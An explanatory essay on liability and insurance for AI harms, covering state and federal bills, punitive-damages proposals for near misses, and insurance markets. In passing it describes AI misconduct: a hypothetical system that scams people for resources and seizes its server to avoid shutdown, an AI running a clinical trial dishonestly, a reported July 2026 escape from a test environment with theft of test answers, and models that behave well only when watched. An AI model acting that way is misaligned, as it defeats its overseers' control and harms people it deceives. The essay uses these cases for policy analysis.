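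The bill's immunity could still cover a large disaster. If an engineer used an AI tool to check the design of a dam, and the dam collapsed because the tool missed a flaw, the people downstream could sue the engineer but apparently not a developer that had met the bill's conditions. The model card the bill requires need only follow industry standards and be as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, so a lax card would pass if all the peers' cards were lax. The bill had not left the Senate Commerce Committee by mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*, and it will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027.

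The March 2025 version of California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have had the attorney general approve private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, its developer would have had a complete defense unless the misconduct was intentional. The bill's sponsor, an organization called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which are unusual allies, both opposed the bill.

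The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), objected that immunity removes a reason to be careful and makes injured people absorb losses they did not cause. It also noted that each certifier would audit its own independence from the industry, and that the attorney general could not change a certifier's plan. The attorney general could revoke a certifier's approval after a model it had certified did serious harm, but this would not help the people already hurt, because the defense depended on whether the model was certified when the injury happened.

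By May 2025 McNerney had reduced the defense to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could rebut (California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025)). Formally this changed little, because a claimant in a negligence case must already prove carelessness, though a certificate might influence a jury. The bill stalled that month and returned in January 2026 with a new state commission that would set standards and approve independent verifiers. According to the trade association BSA, amendments in August removed the commission and clarified that developers did not have to hire a verifier.

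Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, after the Assembly passed it 67 to 6 (LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026)). The law sets criteria for designating verifiers, and a companion law creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029. OpenAI supported both. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) mentions no protection from lawsuits, so legislators seem to have dropped that protection while rewriting the bill. A developer could presumably still show a jury a good audit as evidence of care.

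The Illinois bill SB 3444 offered developers the most protection for the worst events. Senator Bill Cunningham filed it in February 2026, and Cutinello describes it as an OpenAI initiative. It defined "critical harms" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by an AI system doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not be liable for such harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published and followed a safety protocol, and had published a transparency report. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, the developer could also meet the publication conditions by accepting the European Union's safety requirements for its models or by letting a federal agency test them, if it already had a similar protocol.

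SB 3444 almost exactly reverses the Future of Life Institute's proposal, which makes developers strictly liable once a disaster passes a similar threshold. Oddly, a careless developer whose model seriously injured 99 people would face ordinary negligence claims, but one whose model seriously injured 100 might owe nothing to any of them. The $1 billion safeguard in the earlier example would not reduce a developer's liability under the bill unless leaving it out might count as reckless.

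Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that it set the bar very low, and Weil called its approach "pretty indefensible" (Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Wisor said that 90% of the people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability (*Wired*, quoted in Capitol Fax (2026), *It's just a bill*). An advocacy group's poll on a question worded that way probably overstates the opposition, but a majority probably does oppose the exemption.

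OpenAI changed its position in May, when its representative told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the liability shield in SB 3444 and had backed the bill for its other contents (Miller, *It's just a bill*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with a spokesperson's statement in April, which praised the bill's approach, though it did not name the shield. On May 22 the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee, the last step recorded in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

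OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a different bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. From 2028 the largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act therefore gives people hurt by a model no new right to sue.

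### Whether existing law is enough

Those who say existing law is enough can point to the lawsuits already under way. In August 2026 Axios counted a dozen against OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several cases against AI companies, told Axios that consumer-protection and product-liability law could address much of the problem while Washington was deadlocked. He has an interest in that view, but the courts have given him some support. Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies survived a motion to dismiss and led to a settlement, without any new statute on AI liability.

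Settlements do not establish what the law requires. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) used the Garcia case to argue that judges and state legislators lack the tools to handle AI risks consistently or fairly. Weil's reply to Frazier, published by LawAI, argues that liability does not require prior agreement on how dangerous AI is, because damages are based on actual injuries. This argument works well for the chatbot cases but less well for a disaster that is not preceded by smaller injuries.

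The families in these suits also have advantages that victims of a mass disaster would probably lack. They usually know which chatbot was involved, and the conversations may survive on a phone or the company's servers. The precautions they say were missing are fairly easy for a jury to understand. For example, two Illinois bills would require a chatbot to direct a suicidal user to crisis support. A jury would have no comparable standard for deciding whether a lab had properly contained an unfamiliar model.

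If a dozen families each won $50 million from OpenAI, the company would owe $600 million, which it could pay. It would then have good reason to change how ChatGPT talks to people in distress, because another dozen such verdicts would cost as much again. But a developer can't learn from repeated verdicts to avoid a catastrophe if the first one would bankrupt it.

Cases in which a user harms other people are more informative. In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people, and said that ChatGPT had given the suspect "significant advice", according to a Politico article that Currier (2026) reposted. His accusation is unproven, and criminal cases follow different rules from civil suits. But if victims of such an attack sued, a court's ruling on whether the developer had to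 guard against a violent user would also matter after a much larger attack.

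## Whether courts and insurers can price an uninsurable risk

If the victims of the Florida State University shooting won a suit against OpenAI, the jury would have to put a value on two deaths, as juries often do. Weil's plan would have a jury put a value on a catastrophe that didn't happen, which is much harder. Trout would leave most of that valuation to insurers and a survey of experts. Both plans need an estimate that falls when the danger falls, because otherwise a developer gains nothing by making its model safer.

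### Four objections to punitive damages for near misses

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout objects that Weil's use of punitive damages has no precedent and would change all of tort law. Weil told Filan that the effects outside AI would probably be minor, because regulation already displaces tort claims over many other catastrophic risks, such as those from nuclear power. But if punitive damages no longer required malice or recklessness, a hospital whose injured patients seldom sue could owe several times the harm it caused by an ordinary mistake.

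Polinsky and Shavell made the economic case for such punitive damages in 1998, but judges have not adopted it. Weil guesses that many lawyers see punitive damages as a way for society to express disapproval, which a careful but unlucky company does not seem to deserve. In *Cooper Industries v. Leatherman* (2001), the Supreme Court mentioned the theory and remarked that juries do not normally calibrate deterrence so finely.

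Trout also doubts that courts will find enough near misses of the right kind. Weil answers that his plan doesn't need many, as long as each dangerous system has a high chance of causing at least one compensable injury before it causes a catastrophe. In principle no near miss has to occur, because a developer that expects to pay for one will take precautions in advance. He gave Filan the example of a system that scams people online to build up resources and seizes the server it runs on before engineers shut it down. A system might also aim only to finish its task, without trying to avoid getting caught. Even if a particular model would give no warning, a slightly different version might have, and the developer may not know which it has built. But Weil accepts that his plan gives developers too little reason to reduce a risk that is unlikely to produce any warning.

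Another objection is that juries would improvise their estimates, which would vary widely. Weil replies that juries already put a price on pain and suffering without a formula, and that a judge can overturn a figure no reasonable jury could have reached. That check would do little here because experts could defend very different figures. Weil values a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction at $80 billion, so an expert who put the chance at one in a billion would arrive at $80 million, and a judge would struggle to call either figure unreasonable.

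Weil thinks errors matter little if juries get the amount right on average. This holds only if the developer can pay the high awards. Suppose the right award is $1 billion, but nine juries in ten award $100 million and the tenth awards $9.1 billion. The average is still $1 billion, but a developer with $5 billion can't pay the largest award in full, so its expected payment is only $590 million.

Trout's last objection is that punitive damages would give developers very little information about what to fix. Weil would say that a developer knows its own system better than any court does and needs only a reason to look for problems. But the plan would also reward good lawyers, because even though strict liability removes the question of whether the developer was careful, the punitive formula creates new disputes over what the developer should have known and how closely an injury resembles a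 catastrophe.

Most claims settle, so developers might not see many verdicts. Uncertainty about liability can also drive insurers away. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball describes how such uncertainty caused a panic in the insurance market of the 1980s, when vaccine makers, day-care providers and towns could not afford insurance or could not get it at all. That history complicates Weil's proposal that developers face large, unpredictable awards and also buy insurance before they release a model.

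### The Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages

The Constitution forbids states to take property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court has held that this limits punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a jury awarded Ira Gore, an Alabama doctor, $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages because BMW had repainted his new car before selling it to him without telling him. Alabama's highest court cut the punitive damages to $2 million, but the US Supreme Court found even that grossly excessive. It told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compared with the harm, and what fines the law set for similar misconduct.

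The Court was more specific about the ratio in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003). State Farm had refused to settle claims against Curtis Campbell, a driver it insured, which exposed him to a verdict far above his policy limit. The Utah courts awarded Campbell and his wife $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The justices threw out the punitive award and said that few awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and that when the compensation was already substantial, punitive damages might be limited to the same amount.

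The same ruling undermines the economic argument for punitive damages. Utah's highest court had defended the $145 million partly because State Farm would be punished in only one case in 50,000. Polinsky and Shavell would accept such a low chance of punishment as a reason for setting punitive damages at a large multiple of compensatory damages. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the odds of punishment had nothing to do with whether the award was proportionate to the harm.

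*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is probably the largest obstacle for Weil, whose formula counts the possible deaths of millions of people who are not party to the lawsuit. The widow of an Oregon smoker won about $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit, because the company has no chance to answer their claims. Jurors may consider the danger to other people when they decide how reprehensible the conduct was. They may also consider potential harm, but the majority said this means potential harm to the person suing.

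Suppose an AI system runs a clinical trial dishonestly and 20 patients each suffer $1 million of harm. The jury awards them $20 million in compensation and adds $1 billion in punitive damages, 50 times the compensation, for the catastrophe the developer risked. A limit of nine times the compensation would reduce the punitive award to $180 million. If the judge thought $20 million substantial enough for the stricter one-to-one limit, the punitive award would fall to $20 million. An appeals court might overturn even the reduced award if the judge had told the jury to calculate it from the deaths of people outside the lawsuit.

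The patients' lawyers would have one good precedent. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme would have cost its victim far more if it had worked. The main opinion borrowed a West Virginia court's example of a man who fires a gun wildly into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses, which is a near miss in Weil's sense. The lawyers could argue that the 20 patients might themselves have died in the catastrophe. At $10 million per life, the potential harm to them would be $200 million, and a $1 billion award would be only five times that.

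The developer's lawyers would reply that a man who fires into a crowd is likely to hit someone, whereas the catastrophe was unlikely to kill the patients. If each patient had at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying in it, their expected loss from it was at most $10,000 each, which hardly changes the ratio of punitive damages to compensation. A judge who followed *Williams* closely would probably agree with them. But the ratio is a guideline, not a fixed rule. The Oregon courts upheld the $79.5 million punitive award in *Williams* again on other grounds, and in 2009 the Supreme Court let it stand, at about 97 times the compensation.

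### Whether a statute could avoid the problem

The justices in *Gore* were concerned that BMW had no fair warning of how severely Alabama might punish it. Weil told Filan that a statute could give AI companies that warning, and that the Constitution might then not be a barrier. A law that published the formula in advance would tell developers more than Alabama told BMW. It would help less with *Williams*, where the justices also objected that a company cannot defend itself against people who are not in court. A legislature could partly answer this objection by letting developers use their own experts to contest the estimate of catastrophic risk.

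A legislature might do better to avoid punitive damages altogether and set a penalty by statute. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld a $75 award against a railway that had overcharged a passenger by 66 cents, about 114 times the loss. Arkansas had set the range of penalties by law, and the Court said the penalties did not have to match the passenger's loss. Some federal appeals courts have since refused to apply *Gore* to sums set by statute. A legislature could therefore publish a scale of penalties for, say, letting a model of a given capability escape from a test environment.

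Such a scale would have to set amounts, or at least a range, so it would look more like Hanson's fixed formula than Weil's, which has no upper limit. Trout's state indemnity fee avoids these cases more completely, because the developer pays it before anyone is hurt and nobody has to justify it as a punishment.

### Preventing the near misses and keeping the danger

Weil worries that developers might prevent small accidents but leave the catastrophic risk in place. The formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* discourages this by spreading a fixed total of punitive damages over the near misses that still occur, so a developer avoids punitive damages only if there are none.

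A developer can make near misses rare but cannot be sure of preventing them all. The table uses the earlier example of a developer whose uninsurable risk comes to $10 billion in expected harm. The assumptions are that each near miss causes $50 million in injuries, that near misses occur independently, and that the developer can pay any damages it owes. The catastrophic risk is the same in every row.

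| Near misses expected | Chance of at least one | Expected punitive damages under the formula | Expected punitive damages if courts stop at nine times compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 99.9% | $10,000 million | $4,500 million |
| 5 | 99% | $9,930 million | $2,250 million |
| 1 | 63% | $6,320 million | $450 million |
| 0.1 | 10% | $950 million | $45 million |

Weil's answer works when near misses are common, because a developer that cuts their expected number from ten to five saves only about $70 million in punitive damages. But cutting it from one to 0.1 saves more than $5 billion, even though the catastrophe is as likely as before. The elasticity weights don't prevent this, because they only divide the total among the near misses. If superficial fixes can make every kind of near miss rare, shifting damages from one kind to another doesn't help.

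The constitutional limit makes the problem much worse. With a limit of nine times compensation, each near miss costs the developer $450 million in punitive damages, whether the catastrophe it risked was large or enormous. The $1 billion safeguard from the earlier examples halves the catastrophic risk, so under the formula it would cut the award for each of ten near misses from $1 billion to $500 million. Both sums exceed the limit, so the safeguard would save the developer nothing in punitive damages, but preventing one near miss by any means would save it $500 million, including compensation.

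The constitutional limit on punitive damages stops mattering only if the ordinary injuries a model causes add up to at least a ninth of the catastrophic risk. That is about $1.1 billion for a $10 billion risk, and almost $9 billion for the $80 billion that Weil assigns to a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. A developer would probably withdraw a product long before it caused that much harm. The Court's current reading of the Constitution would therefore restrict punitive damages most for the largest risks, which are the ones Weil designed them for.

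Developers could also hide near misses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents, modeled on NASA's aviation database, and compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA partly because they seldom face serious penalties for doing so. A developer that might owe $1 billion for a near miss would have a strong reason not to report it voluntarily, so Weil's plan would need compulsory disclosure.

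### When insurers make their customers safer

Insurance can make people careless because someone else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. In a 2025 article on regulation by insurance, Trout asks when insurers reduce risk enough to outweigh it. That depends partly on how distorted a firm's incentives were before it bought insurance, since an insurer can't improve much on a firm that was already careful. It also depends on whether the insurer finds it worthwhile to inspect its customers, charge the riskier ones more and pay for research.

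Some insurers have measured the risks they cover and tried to reduce them. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and sets each plant's premium partly by the results. Car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal safety agency did, and later lobbied for compulsory airbags. In one recent American study, drivers who agreed to let an insurer monitor them were already safer than average and became 30% safer while monitored.

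Other insurers have increased risk or done very little to reduce it. Trout cites research that found strong evidence of moral hazard in car insurance. Insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims mostly teach them how to avoid lawsuits rather than how to treat their staff better. In cybersecurity, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers hire lawyers who help companies hide damaging information about a breach. This reduces what the insurer pays but makes another breach more likely.

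Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham, both law professors, are the best-known sceptics of insurers as regulators. In their 2022 article *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, they accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm but doubt that this happens reliably. According to Trout, their examples include insurers that undercharged to win customers and failed to coordinate with each other. Competition is part of the reason, because if an insurer pays to make its customers safer, a rival can offer those customers a lower premium without having spent anything. Abraham and Schwarcz agree that small, specialized insurers can be quite effective.

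Trout uses these cases to explain when insurers work hardest to understand and reduce risk. They pay far more attention to a few large customers than to thousands of small ones, and insurance insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get much closer scrutiny. An insurer covering a possible disaster has to study the risk first, because it can't wait for claims and then adjust its prices. Insurers owned by their customers have the best record, because the customers keep the savings from having fewer accidents. The evidence on pollution fits this pattern. Insurance against small, frequent spills sometimes led firms to pollute more, but insurance against large ones, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, tended to reduce them.

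Under negligence, a court mostly compares a firm with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry benefits if everyone's standards stay low. It would push the worst developer up to the usual standard but would have little reason to pay for research that raises that standard. Strict liability removes this problem because the insurer pays for accidents whatever the standard is. Trout and Weil agree on this point.

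Insurers' record on pricing rare disasters is mixed. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack cost them about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers' claims that year came to only about a third of their premiums. Insurers had known that such an attack could happen, but the September 11 attacks and the lengthy COVID lockdowns caught them unprepared, and both times they abruptly raised prices or stopped selling cover. Trout concludes that insurers can price dangers they have thought of, even with poor data, but not dangers they have overlooked. Insurers have now thought of AI-assisted bioweapons, but a $3 billion loss is weak evidence that they could price a disaster a thousand times as large.

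### What insurance AI companies can buy in 2026

Frontier developers hold ordinary business policies, which Trout describes as covering faulty technology, physical injury and, less often, cyberattacks. These policies probably cover most of the harms AI has caused so far, but they almost certainly exclude acts of war, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for any single mistake. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. At $10 million per death, $300 million would cover 30 deaths.

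According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 came from older policies that didn't mention AI but whose general wording happened to cover them. Insurers call this silent cover. They have not charged for it, and many do not know how much of it they have sold. Courts tend to read an ambiguous policy in the customer's favor, so a single large AI accident could produce claims that insurers never expected.

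Insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American policies, filed clauses that took effect in January 2026 and let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. An executive at Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, expects companies to start buying back the cover they have lost.

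The replacement cover is small. Some insurers add limited AI cover to a cyber policy. Others sell separate AI policies, with limits of up to $50 million, for problems such as false answers, leaked data and copyright claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls them expensive, hard to get and often narrow, and estimates that the largest businesses will need 10 to 100 times as much cover. It predicts that insurers could offer policies worth billions by 2030 if they pool their data and agree on standards. Many of its authors work for insurers or brokers, so they may be optimistic about the market. Trout is the lead author and Weil a co-author, though not all the authors endorse everything in it.

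These policies mostly serve businesses that use AI, and they may leave out the failures that matter most for catastrophic risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the models that businesses pay to build on. If one of those models failed, thousands of an insurer's customers could claim at once. For now, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises insurers to exclude losses that start with a failure in the underlying model. That is sensible for the insurers, but a business could then insure against its own mistakes with a model and not against the developer's.

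The wording of a policy can also change what an insurer owes. After September 11, billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. An AI insurer would face a similar question if one flaw in a model led to ten break-ins. If the policy treated the break-ins as one event, the insurer would pay up to its limit once, and the developer would have to pay the rest.

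Insurers also lack a good way to set prices. They usually rely on past claims, but the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, so last year's claims are a poor guide to next year's model. The proposed solution is to base premiums on tests, including attempts to make the system fail. Weil would have juries use similar tests to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Insurers could at least repeat the tests every few months and raise the premium if the results got worse, while a jury would evaluate one model once, probably years after its release.

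*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adapts criteria that Baruch Berliner set out in 1982 to explain why insurers hesitate. These include whether losses happen by chance, whether the largest possible loss has a limit, whether the insurer can assess the risk, and whether both sides can accept the premium. An AI catastrophe does badly on all of these. A terrorist who misuses a model acts on purpose, the worst case has no obvious limit, and insurers have no claims data because no such disaster has happened.

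### What a $2 billion policy would change

Trout thinks insurers could do a lot of good at frontier developers, though not mainly by helping them pay for accidents. Private insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that themselves, though smaller startups might not be able to. Trout guesses that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would behave very differently if his company had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

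The larger problems, in Trout's view, are the race for customers, founders who are more optimistic than most people, and safety research that benefits competitors as much as the company that pays for it. An insurer that covered every leading developer could work against all three, because it would have no stake in which developer won the race and would benefit from research that made any of them safer.

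Trout expects a badly designed insurance requirement to achieve almost nothing. If lawmakers made many AI companies buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them and price the remaining risks from claims as they came in. The largest developers would comply by insuring themselves through companies they owned. So Trout would require only the few leading developers to buy cover, of at least $2 billion each, for catastrophes that the law would name and insurers could not exclude.

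No insurer sells a policy for catastrophic AI risk. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at a premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit, and Trout expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. Lawmakers would therefore have to encourage developers to set up the jointly owned insurer that Trout favors or, if developers refused, force existing insurers to share the risk. American Nuclear Insurers began in much the same way.

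The premium might not reflect the danger. At 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. A typical cyber policy costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of its limit. If the developer's model had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the insurer would expect to pay out only $2 million a year, so the developer would be paying 100 times the expected payout because of the insurer's uncertainty. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a safer AI developer from a more dangerous one. Trout replies that even a crude price would discourage developers from releasing too much too quickly, and that insurers can refuse to cover a developer that skips a precaution, as cyber insurers already do.

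The insurer would still bear losses only up to the policy limit. The $1 billion safeguard that halves the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe would save it $1 million a year in expected claims, because it would not pay for the other $9.998 trillion of harm. It would therefore have no financial reason to insist on the safeguard.

Trout answers that smaller catastrophes are related to larger ones, so preventing the smaller ones should help prevent the larger. Weil makes the same assumption about near misses, but Trout's version is somewhat easier to defend, because a $2 billion accident probably has more in common with a $10 trillion one than a dishonest clinical trial does. How much this helps an insurer depends on the kind of failure. To avoid a $2 billion blackout, an insurer would press a developer for tighter containment and faster monitoring, which would also help against a model that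 tried to escape. It would have much less reason to pay for research into whether a model behaves well only while people are watching it.

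## The liability provisions of California's SB 1047

The central requirement of SB 1047, the best-known American bill on catastrophic AI risk, was that companies training the largest models write a safety plan and follow it. Liability was one way of enforcing that requirement. The bill did not ask juries to set a dollar value on a disaster or require developers to insure against one. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The liability terms changed a good deal over the twelve versions that LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists.

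### The bill as introduced

The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and others of similar ability. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as making it much easier to kill large numbers of people with a biological weapon or to do $500 million of damage in a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A developer that couldn't rule this out needed a safety plan that gave "reasonable assurance" against such harm. It also had to be able to shut the model down, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

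Only the attorney general could sue over these duties. He could seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, and up to 30% for a later violation. A developer that had spent $500 million on those costs risked a penalty of up to $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one, even if no one had been hurt. The court could also award damages to "persons aggrieved" and order the developer to shut the model down. It could order the developer to delete the model only if there had been harm or there was an imminent threat to public safety.

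SB 1047 gave people injured by an AI model no new right to sue, but it would have a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, draft model jury instructions for lawsuits "brought by individuals injured by a hazardous capability". The division would have to consider how rigorous the developer's safety plan was, how it compared with similar companies' plans, whether following it might have prevented the harm, and how carefully the developer had looked for risks. A family suing after an AI-assisted attack would still have to prove negligence, but the judge could give the jury a list of things to look for.

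This was the part of the bill closest to the tort proposals, but it did not last. By June the jury instructions were for cases about violations of the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), and the description no longer mentioned injured individuals. In August legislators removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill. The final bill kept similar considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care in cases brought by the attorney general.

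### What Anthropic asked for

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it would support the bill only with substantial changes. Its main complaint was that the state could sue for large penalties when no harm had occurred. It argued that officials might be wrong about which safety measures worked. Anthropic had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product.

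Anthropic wanted to replace this enforcement with what it called deterrence. Each developer would design and publish its own safety plan. Before any harm occurred, the state would step in only if a company failed to publish or follow its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, the developer's liability would depend partly on the quality of its plan. Anthropic said this should appeal even to people who doubted that the risks were real, since a developer could ignore a danger it didn't believe in and would pay if it was wrong.

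The letter also gave a reason for holding developers responsible for what other people do with their models. If a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, a court would rightly not blame the laptop's manufacturer, which could not have prevented it. But a developer can train a model to refuse, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to investigate how people might misuse a model and to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This duty is much broader than the one the industry's trade groups accept.

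The committee approved the bill on August 15 by 11 votes to 3, with amendments that gave Anthropic much of what it had asked for. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The attorney general could seek civil penalties from developers only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The standard for developers changed from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", as in negligence law, and they would no longer certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. But the state kept more power over audits than Anthropic wanted, and cloud companies still had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

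### What the amendment did to deterrence

Some accounts overstated the amendment's effect. Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, wrote that the attorney general could now seek an injunction only after a catastrophic event. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the final text sent to the governor, contains no such limit. The first version had required harm or an imminent threat for an injunction but not for a penalty, while the final version required it only for a penalty. Calvin pointed out that Californian courts already grant injunctions only against conduct that threatens irreparable injury, so the attorney general would still have needed strong evidence.

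An injunction is also a much weaker deterrent than a penalty. Suppose a developer has spent $500 million on computing power and is tempted to skip $5 million of tests that its duty of care requires, and the attorney general has an even chance of finding out. Under the first version, the developer would expect to pay up to $25 million in penalties for skipping the tests, so it would run them. Under an injunction, a developer that got caught would have to run the tests, but apart from legal fees and delay, it would be no worse off than if it had run them at the start. If it wasn't caught, it would save the $5 million.

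The penalty would still apply if skipping the tests led to harm. If the chance of that was 1%, the expected penalty would be at most $500,000, a tenth of what the tests cost. The developer's main reason to run them would then be the damages it might owe after an accident, and negligence law already made it liable for those.

Anthropic had a good argument that officials could not yet tell which tests were worth requiring, and that penalties might push companies to spend money on whatever the state happened to check. However, the amendment weakened deterrence most for the largest disasters, where the threat of damages works worst because the developer may be unable to pay them. The earlier version would have penalized a company for carelessly risking a $10 trillion catastrophe, such as by skipping tests, while the company could still pay. But it tied the penalty to the cost of the model, not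 to the size of the risk.

### The final text

| | Introduced, February 2024 | Final text, passed August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could sue a developer over safety | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Standard | Rule out hazardous capabilities, or have a plan that gives reasonable assurance against harm | Reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of development cost without labor, then 30% | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% |
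| Condition for the penalty | Any violation | A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat |
| Condition for an injunction | Harm or an imminent threat | None in the bill |
| Damages | To "persons aggrieved" | Yes, without saying whose losses they cover |
| Punitive damages | Not mentioned | Yes, under the state's general rule |

By this stage the bill covered only models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power, along with some expensive adaptations of them. "Critical harm" meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, caused in much the same ways as before. The developer was responsible for harm that its model "materially enabled", so it could be liable for an attack that someone else carried out. Critical harm did not include harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Calvin said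 that a model that pieced together obscure virology papers for someone building a bioweapon would count, because an ordinary person could not have done that.

A court would have judged whether a developer took reasonable care partly by the quality of its safety plan, whether it followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive. The comparison with other developers would have achieved little if everyone's plan was poor. But the requirement to consider how rigorously a developer had investigated the risks would have discouraged ignorance, because a company that refused to study a danger would have struggled to show that its investigation was rigorous.

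The bill allowed a penalty for a violation that caused a death, an injury, damage to property, a theft or an imminent threat to the public, even if no catastrophe followed. If it had been in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's model broke out of its test environment and into Hugging Face, the attorney general could have argued that weak containment breached the developer's duty and that the theft of the test answers triggered the penalty. This is as close as the bill came to Weil's idea of charging for near misses. But if the model's computing power had cost $500 million, the penalty for a first violation could not have exceeded $50 million, however large a disaster OpenAI had risked.

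The bill's punitive damages also differed from Weil's because they followed California's general rule, which requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. A company that knowingly hid a dangerous test result would have faced them, but one that was merely too optimistic probably would not have.

Two clauses dealt with developers trying to escape liability. The first voided any contract that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to customers in return for access to its products. A developer could not, for example, require a hospital to take on its penalties as a condition of buying a model. This clause was not in the version Wiener introduced.

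The second, which was in the bill from the start, concerned corporate structure. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described it as a response to potential "shell games". Suppose a company worth $500 billion trained its models in a subsidiary with $50 million in assets. After an accident, the subsidiary could go bankrupt and the parent would keep its money. Under the bill, a court would hold both companies liable if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit liability and that structure would prevent the state from collecting. The clause would not have helped if the damage exceeded what the parent could pay.

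### What the bill never contained

Neither the first nor the last version of SB 1047 made developers strictly liable, and no committee analysis from the spring or summer describes such a rule. A developer that took reasonable care and still caused a catastrophe would have owed nothing under the bill. None of these documents includes a requirement to buy insurance, a cap on damages, or a fund for victims.

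The bill also gave victims no private right of action. The only private individuals who could sue under it were employees whom a developer had punished or silenced for reporting a danger. However, the bill preserved existing remedies, so victims could still have sued for negligence, and its requirements would probably have helped them. Developers would have had to keep records of their tests for as long as a model was in use plus five years, publish a redacted version of their safety plan, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. If a developer had ignored its own plan, a victim's lawyer could have shown that to a jury.

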